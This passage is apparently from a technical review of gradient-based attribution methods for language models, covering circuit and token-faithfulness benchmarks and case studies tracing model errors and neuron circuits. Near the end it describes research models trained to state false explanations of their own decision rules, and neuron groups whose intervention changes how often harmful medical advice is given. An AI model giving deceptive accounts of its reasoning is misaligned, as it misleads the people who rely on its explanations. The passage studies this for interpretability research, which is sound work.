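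GIM's flatter softmax shows no such sign of a benefit. GIM and AttnLRP have almost the same average, and their CPR differs by at most 0.09 on any test. But they also use different rules for the MLP's nonlinear function, so a loss from GIM's rule could hide a gain from its softmax. Kramár and colleagues' *AtP\**, which recomputes the softmax exactly for each query and key, likewise makes little difference to circuits. In the eight tests with results for both, its CPR is within 0.03 of that of the version without the correction.

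Ablating one component at a time scores 1.15, below the best gradient methods, even though it takes at least 63,000 forward passes per task. Most of the gap comes from the indirect-object task in Gemma and Llama, where ablation scores 0.76 and 0.42, compared with 1.43 and 1.80 for GIM. Ablation beats GIM on four tests, including the same task in GPT-2. The reverse experiment, which restores one component at a time in a counterfactual run, averages only 0.28, as one would expect if the tasks contain many AND patterns.

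Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods ranked components differently from their own method, mainly for MLP blocks and much less for attention heads. The rankings from AttnLRP, expected gradients and single ablations were closer to theirs. GPT-2 has only 12 MLPs, compared with 144 attention heads, so misranking one MLP can lower CPR substantially. If a method ranks an essential MLP last, every smaller circuit lacks it, and CPR can fall to the random level of 0.25. The weaker methods score exactly 0.25 on several tests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

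### Learning the ranking

Mask learning is the main alternative to gradient attribution. It gives each component a mask weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the component its counterfactual value and 1 gives it its actual value. Gradient descent then adjusts these weights to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping as few components as possible. Older versions control the number of components with a penalty, so each circuit size needs its own training run, and the results can depend heavily on the settings.

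Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, trains a single ranking for all sizes. At each step, it draws a random budget *k* and sets the mask weight of component *i* to

αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

where *sᵢ* is the component's score and *c* is the number that makes all the weights add up to *k*. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones like Russian dolls.

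Learning raises the method's CPR from 1.33, about the same as expected gradients, to 2.06. On the test set, the method beat GIM, AttnLRP and every version of IG in all 12 combinations of model and task. However, its results vary between training runs on some tasks. For Llama on ARC Challenge, the main run scored 2.99, while the average over three runs was 2.50.

A single ranking could be too restrictive, because a component's value may depend on how many others remain. To check this, Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods separately for different circuit sizes. On average, the larger circuits contained 97% of a smaller circuit's components with one method and 90% with the other. A single ranking therefore seems to lose little for whole components on these tasks.

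The training also doesn't take much compute for whole components. It takes 500 backward passes per task, which is within the range GIM needs to average its scores over a dataset. For connections, it takes 5,000 passes, the upper end of the range for five-point EAP-IG.

Arora and colleagues report that their method leads MIB's official leaderboard as of September 2026. Its average score for connections on the private test set is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beats the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

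Much of this lead comes from the method's objective, since maximizing the logit difference with budgets drawn evenly from the whole range of circuit sizes is close to maximizing CPR itself. Memorization of the training prompts can't explain the score, because the test data are private. But a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' faithfulness averages more than five times that of the full model, so their CMD must be at least 4.6.

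The leading method is less compact than EAP-IG. For connections on the validation set, its compactness averages 0.83, compared with 0.93 for EAP-IG with five points, although its CPR is higher (6.59 compared with 1.56). When Arora and colleagues drew small budgets more often during training, its compactness rose to 0.92 and its CPR fell only to 6.29. A researcher who wants a small circuit that still gives the right answer therefore has little reason to prefer the leading method to EAP-IG.

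The learned rankings partly generalize across datasets. Arora and colleagues used rankings of Llama's components from one task to build circuits for another, and many worked well on related tasks. The same two attention heads, in layers 15 and 16, ranked near the top for MIB's subtraction task and for separate addition and month-arithmetic tasks. Earlier research on arithmetic in language models had also identified these heads.

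## Tests on tokens: ranking the words of a prompt

Attribution methods can also score the tokens of a prompt to show which words led a model to its answer. The tests resemble those for circuits but replace parts of the prompt instead of parts of the model. When Edin and colleagues tested GIM on tokens, its rankings were far more faithful than those of gradient times input and about as faithful as AttnLRP's. Almost all of the improvement came from combining gradient norm with the layernorm freeze.

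### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness measures how quickly the model's output falls when one removes tokens in order, starting with the highest score. Sufficiency does the same starting with the lowest score. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the important tokens go first, and low sufficiency, because the output should hardly change until the important tokens go. In the version that Edin and colleagues use,

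comprehensiveness = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *i* tokens)] / *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the model's output, *x* is the prompt and *N* is its number of tokens.

Suppose a model gives "A truly wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a method ranks the words in the order "wonderful", "truly", "film", "A". The outputs below are invented to show the calculation.

| Words removed | Output, highest score first | Drop | Output, lowest score first | Drop |
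|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.90 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 60% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 70% | 0.72 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 70% | 0.27 | 70% |
| Average | | 62.5% | | 25% |

The ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.625 and a sufficiency of 0.25. Reversing it would swap the two numbers, since the sufficiency of a ranking is the comprehensiveness of its reverse. A method's ranking would therefore do better in reverse if its comprehensiveness is lower than its sufficiency. A random ranking has the same expected value on both measures.

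Some papers use a different form of sufficiency. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method based on forward passes, measures how much of the model's confidence remains when only the top tokens are kept. Higher scores are better on that version, unlike the one used here, where lower is better.

### Models and datasets

Edin and colleagues tested seven models tuned to follow instructions: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Llama-3.1 8B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B. Every prompt was a yes-or-no question. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried several prompt templates and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy.

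| Dataset | Task | Prompts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a question about a Wikipedia article | 199 | 1,184 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia text | 300 | 336 |
| SciFact | Check a claim against a scientific abstract | 209 | 448 |
| Movie | Classify the sentiment of a film review | 199 | 930 |
| Twitter | Classify the sentiment of a post | 300 | 78 |
| HateXplain | Detect hate speech in a post | 300 | 314 |

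The tests remove a token by replacing it with the token for a blank space, which is also the counterfactual in the attribution scores. This keeps the prompt's length and the other tokens' positions the same. The tests compare GIM with five other gradient-based methods. They exclude methods such as SHAP that estimate scores by running many altered prompts, which takes too much computation on long inputs.

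### GIM against the other methods

The table averages the results on FEVER, HateXplain and Twitter, which cover every type of task except question answering. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Method | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.15, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.35, 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.72 |
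| TransformerLRP | 0.29, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.59 | 0.37, 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | no result | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.69, 0.48 |
| GIM | 0.47, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.68, 0.45 |

GIM scores well above gradient times input in every family, and AttnLRP is the only method that comes close to GIM on Llama and Qwen. The same is true of question answering. On BoolQ, GIM's comprehensiveness is 0.69, 0.72 and 0.60 for Llama 1B, 3B and 8B, compared with 0.66, 0.70 and 0.61 for AttnLRP and 0.18, 0.45 and 0.39 for gradient times input.

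The three datasets in the table allow 30 comparisons between GIM and AttnLRP, counting each measure separately. GIM does better in 18, worse in 8 and equally well in 4. Five of the eight losses are on Qwen 1.5B. Many of these differences are too small to mean much. If scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average over 300 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.012.

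Without TSG, GIM would differ from AttnLRP only in its rule for the MLP's nonlinear function. Edin and colleagues ran this version on Llama 1B and 3B and both Qwen models. On FEVER and Twitter, its comprehensiveness is within 0.03 of AttnLRP's for every model, so the choice of rule makes little difference there. On HateXplain, AttnLRP averages 0.71, GIM without TSG 0.67, and full GIM 0.69. AttnLRP's rule seems to help on this dataset, and TSG makes up part of the difference.

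### Rankings that work better in reverse

Integrated gradients (IG) has a comprehensiveness of 0.00 for Qwen 1.5B on BoolQ, HateXplain and Movie, and 0.03 on FEVER. A ranking made without using the model would score much higher. IG apparently finds the important tokens but gives them the wrong sign. On FEVER, its sufficiency is 0.67, so reversing its ranking would give a comprehensiveness of 0.67 and a sufficiency of 0.03, both better than GIM's 0.51 and 0.31.

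This may be a numerical error. IG's scores should add up to the output for the actual prompt minus the output for the blank one. That difference is probably positive here, because removing tokens usually lowers the output. If most of the scores have the wrong sign, their total should be wrong too, and comparing it with that difference would show whether IG needed more points on its path.

Gradient times input would also score better in all three families if its ranking were reversed. Reversing the ranking swaps its two scores in the table, which gives 0.46 and 0.15 for Gemma and 0.67 and 0.45 for Llama, almost the same as GIM's results. For Llama 8B on FEVER, the reversed ranking would score 0.71 and 0.46, better than GIM's 0.69 and 0.51. But for Llama 1B on the same dataset, it would score 0.56 and 0.39, well behind GIM's 0.62 and 0.26.

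These figures, which follow from the definitions and the published scores, suggest that much of GIM's advantage over the plain gradient comes from getting the signs right, as in the circuit tests. Comparing the methods by the absolute values of their scores would show how much of the advantage remains when signs are ignored. Reversing the gradients is still not a reliable method, because a user would have to know in advance when to do it.

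### What each correction contributes

For Gemma 2B on BoolQ, full GIM has a comprehensiveness of 0.59. It falls to 0.53 without TSG, 0.37 without the layernorm freeze and 0.09 without gradient norm. The last figure is no better than that of uncorrected gradient times input.

Edin and colleagues tested every combination of the three corrections on five models. The averages for SciFact show that the corrections themselves interact.

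| Corrections used | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| TSG | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Layernorm freeze | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Gradient norm | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Layernorm freeze and TSG | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Gradient norm and TSG | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gradient norm and layernorm freeze | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Gradient norm alone raises comprehensiveness by 0.15, and the freeze alone raises it by 0.06. Together they raise it by 0.33. Each alone improves sufficiency by about 0.05, and together they improve it by 0.34.

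One possible explanation is that each correction leaves an error that limits the other. If σ, the scaling factor of a normalization layer, is not frozen, the scores still cancel there, even if the model's products divide credit well. If σ is frozen but the products don't halve the gradient, every product counts some changes twice, and cancellation no longer reduces the total. The excess can then grow from layer to layer.

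The results behind these averages differ widely between models. The freeze alone raises comprehensiveness from 0.27 to 0.52 for Llama 1B but lowers it from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen 1.5B. For Qwen 3B, gradient norm alone reaches 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 of full GIM. In the classifiers that Ali and colleagues studied, freezing σ alone helped on all nine datasets, so its effect evidently depends on the model.

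TSG adds nothing to the SciFact averages. Across all six datasets and the same five models, adding it to the other two corrections raises comprehensiveness from 0.66 to 0.67 and lowers sufficiency from 0.32 to 0.29. About two-fifths of the improvement in sufficiency comes from one case, Qwen 3B on HateXplain, where sufficiency is 0.91 without TSG and 0.51 with it.

TSG can also make attributions worse. For Qwen 1.5B on FEVER, removing TSG raises comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.62. Edin and colleagues noticed that this model's gradients are about a hundred times larger than the other models', but couldn't establish that this was the cause. Size alone can't explain the drop, because multiplying every score by 100 leaves their order unchanged. Excluding Qwen 1.5B, TSG's average gain is larger but still modest, at 0.02 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency.

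### How much the temperature matters

Edin and colleagues chose TSG's temperature of 2 using results for Gemma 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, and both datasets are in the main comparison. This could make GIM look better than it would on new data. But they used only one of the seven models to choose the temperature. TSG also helps by a similar small amount on the other four datasets, raising comprehensiveness by about 0.01 and lowering sufficiency by about 0.02.

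They later ran GIM at temperatures from 1 to 100. TSG has no effect at a temperature of 1, and its recomputed weights are almost equal at 100. The table shows the results averaged over five models on BoolQ, FEVER, Movie and SciFact.

| Temperature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

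Edin and colleagues conclude that each pair of model and dataset has a best temperature and that high temperatures make the results worse. But the loss is small, and most of the loss in sufficiency comes from Qwen 1.5B. For the other four models, sufficiency is 0.25 at a temperature of 1, 0.22 at 2 and 0.24 at 100. For Gemma 2B on BoolQ, comprehensiveness rises slightly over the range of temperatures, from 0.53 to 0.61.

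The published sweep also appears to contain a mistake. The results for temperatures of 1.5 and 2.5 are identical for every model, dataset and measure, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The table above leaves out both temperatures.

Token rankings are therefore weak evidence for the theory behind TSG. If attention self-repair often hid important tokens, correcting for it should noticeably improve the rankings. Most of a token's score may instead reach it through routes that TSG doesn't change, such as the value vectors and the skip connections. The circuit tests are also inconclusive, since GIM and AttnLRP score about the same on whole components.

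### Layer by layer

An attribution method can also score the representations at a given layer by stopping the backward pass there instead of continuing to the embeddings. In an earlier version of their paper, Edin and colleagues did this for each layer of Llama 1B, Llama 3B and Gemma 2B. They cumulatively replaced the representations with the layer's average and computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency as before. They compared GIM with attribution patching, IG and a version of *AtP\** with only its softmax correction.

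GIM was clearly the most faithful in the early layers, while IG was slightly better in the middle and late layers. This fits the idea that errors accumulate on the backward pass. A score for an early layer passes back through the products, normalization layers and attention heads of nearly the whole model, so GIM has many errors to correct. It has fewer to correct in a late layer, which has few operations above it. IG took several days per dataset for the two larger models, so GIM is much more practical for a full sweep.

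Every method did worse in the top layers. Edin and colleagues could not tell whether the rankings became less faithful there or whether the best achievable score changed. Both could happen if the attention heads have already moved most of the relevant information to the final position. Replacing representations at the other positions would then have little effect, regardless of the order in which they were replaced.

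### Prompts full of blanks

A prompt with many of its words replaced by spaces is unlike ordinary text. If the output falls, the model may have lost the evidence for its answer, or it may be reacting to the strange input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of an intervention and the intervention is valid. Masking tokens is valid if the model saw masked contexts during training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because sensitivity to tiny changes needn't match the effect of removing words. Methods that remove words from an ordinary model's prompt fail the second.

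Comprehensiveness gives every removal equal weight in its average, which makes the problem worse. Half of the score comes from prompts that have lost more than half of their tokens. A BoolQ prompt has 1,184 tokens on average, so the 12 highest-ranked tokens determine only about 1% of the score, although a user who reads an explanation will probably look at just those few.

One reply is to remove information gradually, with soft versions of the two measures. These perturb all the tokens at once, and each token's score determines how much of its information the model keeps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this can be unfair to some methods. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but if a score is the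 share of information kept, the first method keeps 80% on average and the second 20%. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount.

Another response is to retrain the model on the altered text, so that text with gaps is no longer unlike its training data. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that retraining-based tests ranked attribution methods in the same order as its ordinary tests. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs don't always change which method scores best, although it doesn't establish this for GIM and AttnLRP.

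Even when the altered text itself causes no problems, a model may not depend on the words that contain the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed whole sentences from the context of generated biographies and found that the output degraded only up to a limit under every method, because models can produce plausible text from memory. The same could happen on BoolQ and FEVER, where a model that has memorized the relevant Wikipedia article can answer correctly without the evidence. Even a perfect ranking would then have low comprehensiveness.

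### Scores with different limits

The best and worst possible scores also depend on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with functions of four inputs, where each input equals 1 and is removed by setting it to 0. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in output that both comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure. With exact attribution scores, a linear function with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while one with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 has a comprehensiveness of 0.90. The second value is higher because that function relies mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner.

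Interactions also change the limits. The next two functions each take two pairs of inputs, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In the OR version, a pair adds its weight if either of its inputs is 1, and in the AND version only if both are.

| Function | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread over several inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, mostly one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR pairs | 0.325 | 0.60 |
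| AND pairs | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the AND function scores higher than the best ranking for the OR function, because removing one input makes AND false, while OR stays true until both are removed. The highest possible score also varies between trained models. On one dataset, it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

This affects comparisons between the model families above. GIM's comprehensiveness is 0.47 on Gemma and 0.68 on Llama, but this may not mean that it explains Gemma less well, because Gemma's scores may lie in a lower range. GIM's sufficiency is also much lower on Gemma, and the gap between the two measures is larger there (0.30, compared with 0.24 on Llama).

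*Normalized AOPC* rescales each score so that 0 is the lowest possible value for that model and prompt and 1 is the highest. Finding these limits exactly requires testing every order of removal, so the paper does this only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts, it extends several promising orders one token at a time and keeps the best at each step. If five orders are kept at each step, estimating both limits for a prompt of 1,184 tokens would still take about seven million forward passes.

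Comparing GIM with other methods on a single prompt doesn't require this correction, because the same limits apply to every method. Rescaling can still change an average over many prompts, since it gives more weight to prompts whose scores fall in a narrow range. It would probably preserve a large lead, but might not preserve the small differences between GIM and AttnLRP.

### A model that always answers yes

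Llama 1B classifies about half of the film reviews and half of the Twitter posts correctly, because it labels almost all of them positive. It correctly identifies none of the negative reviews and fewer than 1% of the negative posts. Other models also favor one label, but less strongly. On HateXplain, Llama 8B detects all the hateful posts but also labels 79% of the harmless ones as hateful.

Edin and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe how the model works, whether or not the model solves the task. Their results partly support this. For Llama 1B on film reviews, GIM has a comprehensiveness of 0.71 and a sufficiency of 0.19, so it finds tokens that the output depends on. But these tokens may belong to the question or the instructions rather than the review, so the result is little evidence of whether GIM can identify the words that express sentiment.

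It is also unclear which prompts the tests used. Edin and colleagues write that they sampled examples that every model had answered correctly. If so, the film reviews would all have to be positive, since Llama 1B never gets a negative one right. But the published accuracies suggest that the tests on three datasets included prompts that some models got wrong. Llama 1B's accuracy on Movie, 49.75%, corresponds to 99 correct answers on the test's 199 prompts, and the accuracies on BoolQ and SciFact also match the sizes of those test sets. If the tests had included only prompts that every model answered correctly, every model would have scored 100%.

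### Token tests by other researchers

Most recent token tests were published with a new method, and the method's developers report that it wins. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds second derivatives to the gradient and comes first on all five measures in one of its evaluations. GiLOT, whose evaluation procedure HETA borrowed, comes second. *DePass* reports higher comprehensiveness and sufficiency than its competitors on Llama and Qwen models, including the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 that Edin and colleagues used.

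Some of these tests avoid averaging over the whole prompt. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* removes only the top *K* tokens and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls, then keeps only those *K* tokens and measures how much of the probability remains. Both measurements focus on the tokens a user would look at first. However, the paper replaces the embeddings of removed tokens with vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any token, so the altered prompts may be even less like the model's training data than prompts full of spaces.

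*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses several measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity (the error in predicting how the output responds to random perturbations). It covers six models but only seven prompts. Seven prompts may be enough to identify a very poor method, but distinguishing GIM from AttnLRP would take hundreds, scored with both methods and with the same replacement for removed tokens.

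## Corrected gradients in use: tracing model errors and neuron circuits

Benchmarks compare attribution methods, but people use attribution scores to explain what a model did. In 2026, three research groups used modified backward passes to study mistakes on standard benchmarks, the neurons behind particular answers, and models with a hidden decision rule. They used AttnLRP or RelP rather than GIM. Like GIM, both methods hold the normalization scale σ constant and halve the gradient in gated MLPs.

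### Why a model prefers the wrong token

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the causes of failures on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (acting as an agent with tools), MATH and EvalPlus (writing code). For each failure, they found the first token where the model went wrong and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. The output they explain is

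z = logit of the wrong token − logit of the replacement

A positive score means that a part of the prompt pushed the model towards the mistake, and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards the replacement.

For example, one prompt asks for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. In the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B, the word "commas" in the prompt has a clearly negative score, which means it counts against writing a comma.

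The method needs a clear pair of tokens, which most failures lack. Tan and colleagues required that the replacement lead to a correct answer and that *z* exceed 1, so that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the replacement. Only about 200 of 926 failures qualified. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two-thirds of all failures because no replacement met the requirement. The results therefore apply to mistakes that a single token can fix, not to errors that build up over many steps.

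### Batching the backward passes

The same backward pass also scores every hidden state (the residual stream at one position after one layer). These scores don't show which earlier states a later state got its information from. To trace this, Tan and colleagues build an attribution graph, with hidden states as nodes and the credit that passes between them as edges.

The credit of a later state *h* is the dot product of *h* and *g*, where *g* is the gradient at *h* from the first backward pass. A second backward pass divides this credit among the states of an earlier layer. It backpropagates the dot product to that layer with *g* held constant, and each earlier state's share is its value times its gradient. Suppose every state is a single number, with *h* = 0.5*a* + 2*b*, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 2. Then *h* is 3 and its credit is 6. The gradient of 2*h* is 1 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so the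 edge from *a* gets 2 × 1 = 2 and the edge from *b* gets 1 × 4 = 4.

This requires a separate backward pass for each later state, or *n* passes per pair of layers for a prompt of *n* tokens. Tan and colleagues reduce the number by batching. They process *B* identical copies of the earlier layer side by side and backpropagate the credit of a different later state in each copy. The copies don't affect one another, so a single pass gives the incoming edges of *B* states. With 1,508 tokens and *B* = 8, a pair of layers takes 189 passes instead of 1,508.

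Batching saves time only while the GPU has spare capacity, because the total arithmetic stays the same. With Qwen3-0.6B and a 252-token prompt, a batch of 16 cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. With a 1,508-token prompt, a batch of 8 cut it from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds, but a batch of 16 took 3.45 seconds. Memory use grows in proportion to batch size.

### Which failures the scores explain

Tan and colleagues could identify a cause for most of the selected failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus from the token scores alone. The most common cause was too little weight on a relevant token, as with "commas".

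The graph helped with some of the others. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request and give its answer in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The token scores gave substantial weight to both options. In the graph, the brackets move ahead at layer 16, but "First" makes several large contributions between layers 18 and 23 and overtakes them. This locates the mistake in the later layers but doesn't explain why it happens there.

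Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, then predicted 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A graph of whole hidden states can show which positions mattered, but not how the model estimates a power. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the estimate would require tracing individual neurons.

Whether a score "explains" a failure is also a matter of judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of another set of cases from EvalPlus.

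To check the token scores, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP, which assigns no credit to queries and keys, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The test counts any change in the top prediction as a success, so the new token may also be wrong. The plain-gradient score also appears to be the length of the gradient vector, which has no sign and can't distinguish tokens that caused the mistake from tokens that opposed it, so some of the two LRP methods' advantage may come from having signed scores. The paper reports no ablations of the graphs' states or edges, so the graphs have no comparable check.

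The same caution applies to a comparison across model sizes. Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval mistakes, and their scores became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, but the scores would tend to become more negative anyway, because *z* becomes negative when a model corrects a mistake. The change in the instructions' scores is more informative, since their total was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones.

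### Circuits made of neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so ablating them one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of forward passes per token. RelP scores them all in one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses RelP's published rules, including frozen attention weights, to find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. The researchers selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs, then tested them on 40 other pairs by replacing all the remaining neurons with their average values.

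Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of it. Integrated gradients, with ten backward passes per example, generally needed more neurons to do as well. The researchers ran these ablations on the original model, so the results don't depend on RelP's approximations being correct.

The definition of a neuron mattered even more than the attribution method. Earlier circuit studies usually treated the entries of an MLP's output as neurons. The paper instead uses the entries just before the MLP's final matrix, and its circuits were about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each of these entries separately, which makes individual entries more likely to take on their own roles, while the final matrix mixes them together. The definition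 may also partly explain why neuron circuits in RelP's own tests on Pythia-70M were so large.

For this task, the neuron circuits found with RelP were about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Those features take extra training and reproduce the model's activations imperfectly.

A circuit of 200 neurons still doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because neuron circuits leave out attention heads, which keep running during the test. Connections also far outnumber neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference.

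They also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. RelP identified 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In a test of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These interventions confirm that the neurons affect the answer, but the researchers chose both the neurons and the factors by hand.

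### Grouping the neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and labelling. For each neuron in a circuit, their program calculates which prompt tokens its activation depends on and which output logits it raises or lowers. The program then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either one is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. This mostly keeps neurons with opposite effects on the answer in separate groups. Language models then describe each group.

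On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when each was set to zero on its own, possibly because of self-repair.

Arora and colleagues also applied the program to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user has lost track of which of five leftover pills to take, and the model may recommend taking all five. They traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt, then set each group of neurons to zero or doubled it. Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful.

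| Group of neurons | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations predict. The second responds to the word "ridiculous", which the user applies to the model's earlier advice. The other two groups do the opposite of what their correlations predict. Setting "medication safety deflection" to zero eliminated the harmful responses, even though its label suggests that it protects the user and harmful advice was less common in variants where it had a higher attribution score. Some interventions also damaged the text. Setting "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the share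 of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

### Models with a known rule

Nobody knows the full reason for a benchmark failure or a piece of bad advice, so these explanations can't be checked against a known answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes such a check possible by training 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to follow known rules. Each copy reads ten facts about, for example, a car and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy it. The copy's rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the facts.

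A third of the models also learned to state their true rule as a reason, and another third learned to state a false rule based on other facts. The rest learned no explanations. This design tests whether a tool adds anything to asking the model. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information its output adds about the model's answers, measured in nats. If *I* is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points.

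In the test, GPT-5.1 receives a model's answers to ten random cases, along with one tool's output for them, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other cases. The first three columns give the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions. The last column uses F1 to measure how well the facts in the rule match the right ones, penalizing both missing and superfluous facts.

| Information added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanations learned | Accuracy, true explanations learned | Accuracy, false explanations learned | F1, no explanations learned |
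|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing with learned features | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise RelP did best, followed by the plain gradient, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. RelP helped much more with naming the facts than with predicting answers, because predicting answers also requires knowing the rule's thresholds, such as a maximum price. A tree that uses four facts has 15 decision points, and knowing which facts matter isn't enough to reconstruct them.

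The gains in accuracy are modest. A simple program that uses only the ten answers and the assumption that the rule is a decision tree reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. This is about as accurate as the plain gradient and, for models with false explanations, almost as accurate as RelP. The comparison between RelP and the plain gradient also doesn't isolate the effect of RelP's backward rules, because the plain gradient is again the length of the gradient vector, without multiplication by the input.

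Zhong and colleagues also analysed the scores without relying on GPT-5.1 to interpret them. For the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule, after accounting for which fact it was and its value. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for the plain gradient and at most 2% for the other tools they analysed. The scores from some of those other tools depended mainly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

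Zhong and colleagues checked the tools' results against the planted rules instead of running ablations. Every model followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases, so the facts in the rule determine its answers. Changing a fact and rerunning the model would test that fact directly, but it would count as an extra question. A backward pass gives information about such changes from the cases already at hand, which is most useful when there are few. With three cases instead of ten, RelP's lead over using the answers alone grew to about 10 points for models without truthful explanations.

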